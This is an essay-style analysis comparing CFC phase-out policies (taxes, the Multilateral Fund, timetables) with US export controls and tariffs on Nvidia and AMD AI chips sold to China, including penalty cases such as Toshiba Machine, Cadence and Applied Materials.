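Toolmakers have more to gain from this approach. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, and the new factories need machines from ASML, Applied Materials and their competitors. Companies that took the money also had to agree not to expand advanced chip production significantly in China for ten years. Congress passed the act mainly to get more factories at home, not to compensate toolmakers for export controls. Some chipmakers would have built new factories without the grants, so the extra demand for tools was smaller than the total suggests.

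### The tax on CFCs

A limit on supply can make the remaining product more profitable, and a government may want some of that profit. Congress passed the American tax on CFCs in the budget act of December 1989, not in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, where Maxwell and Briscoe place it. From January 1990 producers and importers paid $1.37 a pound on CFC-11 and CFC-12, and the rates for other chemicals depended on how much they damaged ozone. Congress raised the $1.37 rate to $3.35 in 1993, $4.35 in 1994 and $5.35 in 1995. It also taxed imported goods containing or made with CFCs, so American manufacturers did not face untaxed foreign competition.

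The first rate of the CFC tax was about $3 a kilogram, roughly twice the 1987 price of CFCs. With the tax, CFCs cost about as much as the cheapest new substitutes, according to the EPA experts' estimates. The 1995 rate was nearly $12 a kilogram, more than the highest of those estimates. The tax exempted HFCs and HCFCs, so it helped DuPont's new products while reducing the profit on the old ones.

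Suppose, for illustration, that a producer may sell only 100 units, each costs 1 to make, and buyers will pay 4 each for that quantity. The scarcity rent is 3 a unit. A tax of 2 a unit leaves the price at 4 and cuts the rent to 1, so the producer pays the whole tax. A tax of 4 a unit would push the price to at least 5, and buyers would want fewer units than the 100 allowed.

The CFC tax probably helped reduce demand for CFCs, but it also made smuggling profitable. The tax raised close to $3 billion in its first five years, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that demand for CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell even faster than DuPont had expected. By the mid-1990s, criminals were bringing untaxed CFCs into the United States, often from countries with later phaseout dates, and selling them to garages for use in older cars.

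### A share of Nvidia's sales in China

In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling two AI chips to China, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308. Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement", according to Fortune (2025).

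Little money was at stake. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* puts H20 revenue under the August licences at about $60 million, so 15% would have been about $9 million. It is unclear whether Nvidia paid it.

In December Trump approved the H200 for sale and raised the share to 25%. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved* quotes him as saying the payment would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. The following month he imposed the payment as a 25% tariff on imports of the H200 and AMD's MI325X, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs for national security reasons.

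TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so a direct sale to China would not normally incur an American tariff. The government therefore required exporters to send the chips to the United States for independent testing first (HotHardware, *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*). Chips that stay in American data centres are exempt from the tariff (Jacobs, *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*).

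The detour was partly a response to legal doubts. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the Commerce Department from charging fees for licence applications. Industry sources cited in Techzine's *US introduces AI chip tariffs and skims revenue from Nvidia and AMD* said that officials chose a tariff because it would be easier to defend than direct payments.

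That is probably true. The detour through the United States gives the government an import to tax, but it also turns a shipment from Taiwan to China into a US export. A court might still decide that a tariff that exempts chips staying in the country is really a tax on exports. The companies that pay the tariff have the best standing to sue, but they also need the government's licences.

The tariff still leaves Nvidia a good reason to sell. In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia gives a gross margin of 75% and counts tariffs as part of the cost of its products. At that margin, Nvidia would make a gross profit of $75 on a $100 chip before the tariff and $50, a third less, after it, if the tariff applies to the full sale price. The company said the arrangement "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America", Jacobs reports. It was praising permission to sell, so its support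 is weak evidence on whether a payment can persuade a firm to accept a restriction.

### How much has the tariff raised?

The tariff could raise little at first because hardly any chips were shipped. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August the Chinese government let ByteDance and Tencent import some, but most of the chips each company had American permission to buy had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

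Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Chinese sales in the quarter to October came from licensed Hopper products. If all of these were H200s and the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government would have collected $600 million. The actual amount is not public. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, reports that Kress said on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping such products to China, but did not explain why.

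The number of chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong makes the total harder to estimate. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were there awaiting permission to enter the mainland. At an assumed $30,000 each, Nvidia's reported sales would equal only 80,000 chips. Most of the chips in Hong Kong must therefore be missing from that sales figure, unless the count is wrong or the price was far lower. If all 600,000 had passed through the United States at that value, the tariff would have been $4.5 billion.

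### Why the tax and the share pull in opposite directions

Congress taxed CFCs while the treaty was steadily reducing their production, so the revenue would eventually disappear if the policy worked. The rising tax also made producers less keen to keep selling CFCs and more interested in untaxed substitutes.

The government's revenue from chip exports, by contrast, grows when more chips go to the buyer that the control is meant to restrict. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 of the more than 3.4 million chips requested, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). At $30,000 per chip, a 25% tariff would raise about $6.6 billion from the approved chips, and approving the rest could in theory have added about $19 billion. Some of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon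 says have ties to the Chinese military.

Revenue did not necessarily drive the approvals. Even $19 billion is small in a federal budget of trillions, and the government did not approve most of the chips requested. Nvidia also sought permission to sell its better Blackwell chips, which would have brought in more, but the administration did not grant it. Still, taking a share of export revenue gives officials a financial reason to approve doubtful cases. It also makes the control look negotiable, which encourages companies to spend money on lobbying.

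Another condition of the H200 licences works better than the tariff. According to Financial Express, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use. This sets an upper limit on Chinese sales, which the tariff does not, and Nvidia has to serve the American market if it wants to sell more in China.

### What did Toshiba pay?

Penalties give firms a reason to obey a control but not to support it. The best-known case came to light in 1987. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, had sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines for shaping submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. Japan and Norway both belonged to CoCom, the Western group that restricted sales of strategic goods to communist countries. Toshiba Machine got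 its export licences by describing the machines as simpler models.

The machines arrived between 1982 and 1984. Western officials learned of the sale when a former employee of a trading company involved in it wrote to CoCom in late 1985. American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, though critics pointed out that Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

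A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, for a sale of about $17 million, and gave two employees suspended prison sentences. The other consequences were more serious. The Japanese government stopped the company's exports to communist countries for a year, and the parent company's chairman and president resigned. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and barred the American government from buying most Toshiba products, both for three years.

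The Senate first voted to ban all of Toshiba's exports to the United States, worth well over $2 billion a year, but American companies that relied on Toshiba's parts helped persuade Congress to accept a narrower ban. A severe penalty can therefore fail because it would also hurt the firm's customers, and barring Nvidia or ASML from a market presents the same difficulty. Still, Japan lengthened its maximum prison sentences for illegal exports, and in 1989 Japanese industry set up a centre to help companies comply with the controls.

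### Recent penalties

American penalties have grown since then, at least compared with the sales.

| Company and year | Customer | Approximate sales | Approximate penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine, 1988 | Soviet Union | $17 million | $16,000 (court fine only) | 0.1% |
| Seagate, 2023 | Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chinese military university | $45 million | $141 million | 310% |
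| Applied Materials, 2026 | SMIC | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |

Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty to selling to China's National University of Defense Technology, which bought under another name. Some Cadence employees in China knew who the customer was. Applied Materials sent partly built machines from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished them and shipped them to SMIC. Applied Materials did not face criminal charges.

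The Applied Materials penalty was the civil maximum, which for large sales is twice the value of the transaction. Whether that deters a company depends on its profit and its chance of being caught:

chance needed to deter = profit margin / (penalty / sales)

If the penalty is twice the value of the prohibited sales, a company with a 50% profit margin loses money on average only if its chance of being caught is above 25%. At Nvidia's 75% gross margin, the chance would have to be above about 38%. Seagate's penalty was more than twice what the Commerce Department estimated it had earned from the sales, but only 27% of the value of those sales. With a 75% margin, a company fined 27% of its sales would make a profit even if it were certain to be caught.

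The calculation leaves out prison, lost licences, legal fees and damage to reputation, which may deter executives more than the fine does. It also leaves out delay, which weakens deterrence. Applied Materials made its shipments in 2021 and 2022 and settled in 2026, while the Cadence sales began in 2015. Penalties are also less effective in a trade with many resellers, because a company may prefer not to know where its products go, and prosecutors have to prove that its ignorance was deliberate.

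### Paying firms to stop

There are few clear cases of governments compensating producers for a control, and the best concern CFCs. In 1990 the richer members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund to help developing countries comply. Much of the money helped factories that used CFCs, but the fund also paid producers to close. In 1999 it agreed to pay about $150 million to close China's CFC production and about $82 million to close India's. Both countries ended almost all their production before the 2010 deadline.

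These payments went to producers that could not easily compete in substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe report that governments promised developing countries easier access to the new technology but rejected mandatory licensing. DuPont and the other large producers could therefore keep control of their processes, while public money helped their smaller competitors leave the old business.

Paying producers to close CFC plants did not guarantee that production would end for good. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The most likely source was new, illegal production. Emissions fell after the Chinese government tightened enforcement.

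A badly designed payment can also encourage production of the substance it is meant to control. Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. A United Nations climate programme let them earn carbon credits by destroying the HFC-23. For some factories, these credits were worth more than the HCFC-22, which gave them a reason to keep making that gas. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

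The United States has also compensated sellers for a buyer control. When President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980, his administration took over exporters' contracts and bought grain to support prices. This covered some of the immediate losses, but many farmers opposed the embargo anyway. Compensation also could not stop the Soviet Union from finding other suppliers. Argentina refused to join the embargo and sold the Soviets much more grain. President Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981.

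No government appears to have paid Nvidia or ASML for sales lost to chip controls. Paying Nvidia would be hard to justify when it earned $65.3 billion in a single quarter. A small toolmaker that depends on a few Chinese customers would have a better case for compensation. Compensation need not be in cash. France, for example, gave up its sale of a reprocessing plant to South Korea and later sold reactors there instead.

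### Giving firms time

A predictable timetable costs a government less than compensation and can be worth a lot to a firm that must replace factories or products. The original Montreal timetable froze CFC consumption in 1989, then required a 20% cut from 1993 and a 50% cut from 1998. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, industry mainly wanted the transition to fit the introduction of new products and not make existing equipment obsolete.

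Dugoua argues that modest but binding targets led companies to innovate, which lowered the expected cost of the next cut and made stricter targets easier to negotiate. This explains convincingly how the treaty grew, but it also means the timetable was less predictable than it looked. Governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992. Firms that had expected to use HCFCs for decades had reason to complain, although a slower schedule would have damaged the ozone layer more.

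American chip rules have been much harder to predict. With more notice of the 2025 licence requirement for the H20, Nvidia could have sold the chips or cancelled orders for parts, and avoided much of its $4.5 billion charge.

But advance notice is riskier with a buyer control, because the buyer can stockpile, as Chinese companies did with lithography machines and memory. A government can prevent some stockpiling by announcing the general direction early and freezing sales to the barred buyer at once, while giving the firm time to redirect its production. It can also commit to leaving a threshold unchanged for a fixed period, though it may regret this if the technology changes quickly.

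### What willing firms can contribute

Once a firm accepts a control, it can supply knowledge that governments lack. Many members of the Montreal Protocol's technical panels came from industry and could say which uses of CFCs had a workable replacement. Chip companies could tell officials which specifications matter for training AI models, or which spare part an advanced factory cannot run without.

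Firms can also check their customers. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a component made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC told the American government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the component. The checks came too late to stop earlier shipments, but TSMC could identify the customer from its own records. Location tracking would add information about where chips go after the sale.

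Refusing service can take effect faster than any court case. Within days of the October 2022 American rules, Lam Research and KLA began withdrawing staff from YMTC's memory factory in Wuhan. A refusal is less effective when only one supplier knows about the problem. Other suppliers had no official warning about Megaspeed for about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Governments could require firms to report such refusals confidentially, so that a suspect customer cannot just buy from another seller.

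Firms that help write a rule also try to make it suit them. Irving Shapiro, DuPont's chairman from 1974, thought cooperating with government worked better than resisting every law. In 1976 he had Richard Heckert work with Congress and the EPA on drafts of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which made companies test new chemicals at their own expense. Shapiro later said the bill was "a lot better than it would have been" if industry had simply fought it. DuPont could afford such testing more easily than a small competitor, though the public also had good reason to want it.

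A producer's technical advice can be both expert and self-serving. In 1990 DuPont's Dwight Bedsole warned Congress to be sceptical of claims that technologies other than HCFCs were viable in the near term for all current uses. He was right that refrigeration had few ready alternatives, but DuPont also had large plans for HCFCs. Officials could have compared his advice with advice from customers such as electronics makers. For chip controls, officials could consult cloud companies and independent engineers, and publish the reasons for each threshold so that competitors can challenge it.
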